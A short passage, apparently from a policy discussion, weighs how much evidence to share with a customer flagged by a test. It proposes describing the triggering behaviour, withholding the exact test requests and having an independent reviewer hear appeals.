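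Sharing all the evidence with the customer would make mistakes easier to correct. For example, a clinic could point out that medical data flagged as false comes from a standard database. But a hostile customer could use the same details to prepare for the test. A reasonable compromise is to describe the behaviour that caused the alarm, withhold the exact requests used in the test, and have someone who did not make the first decision hear the appeal.
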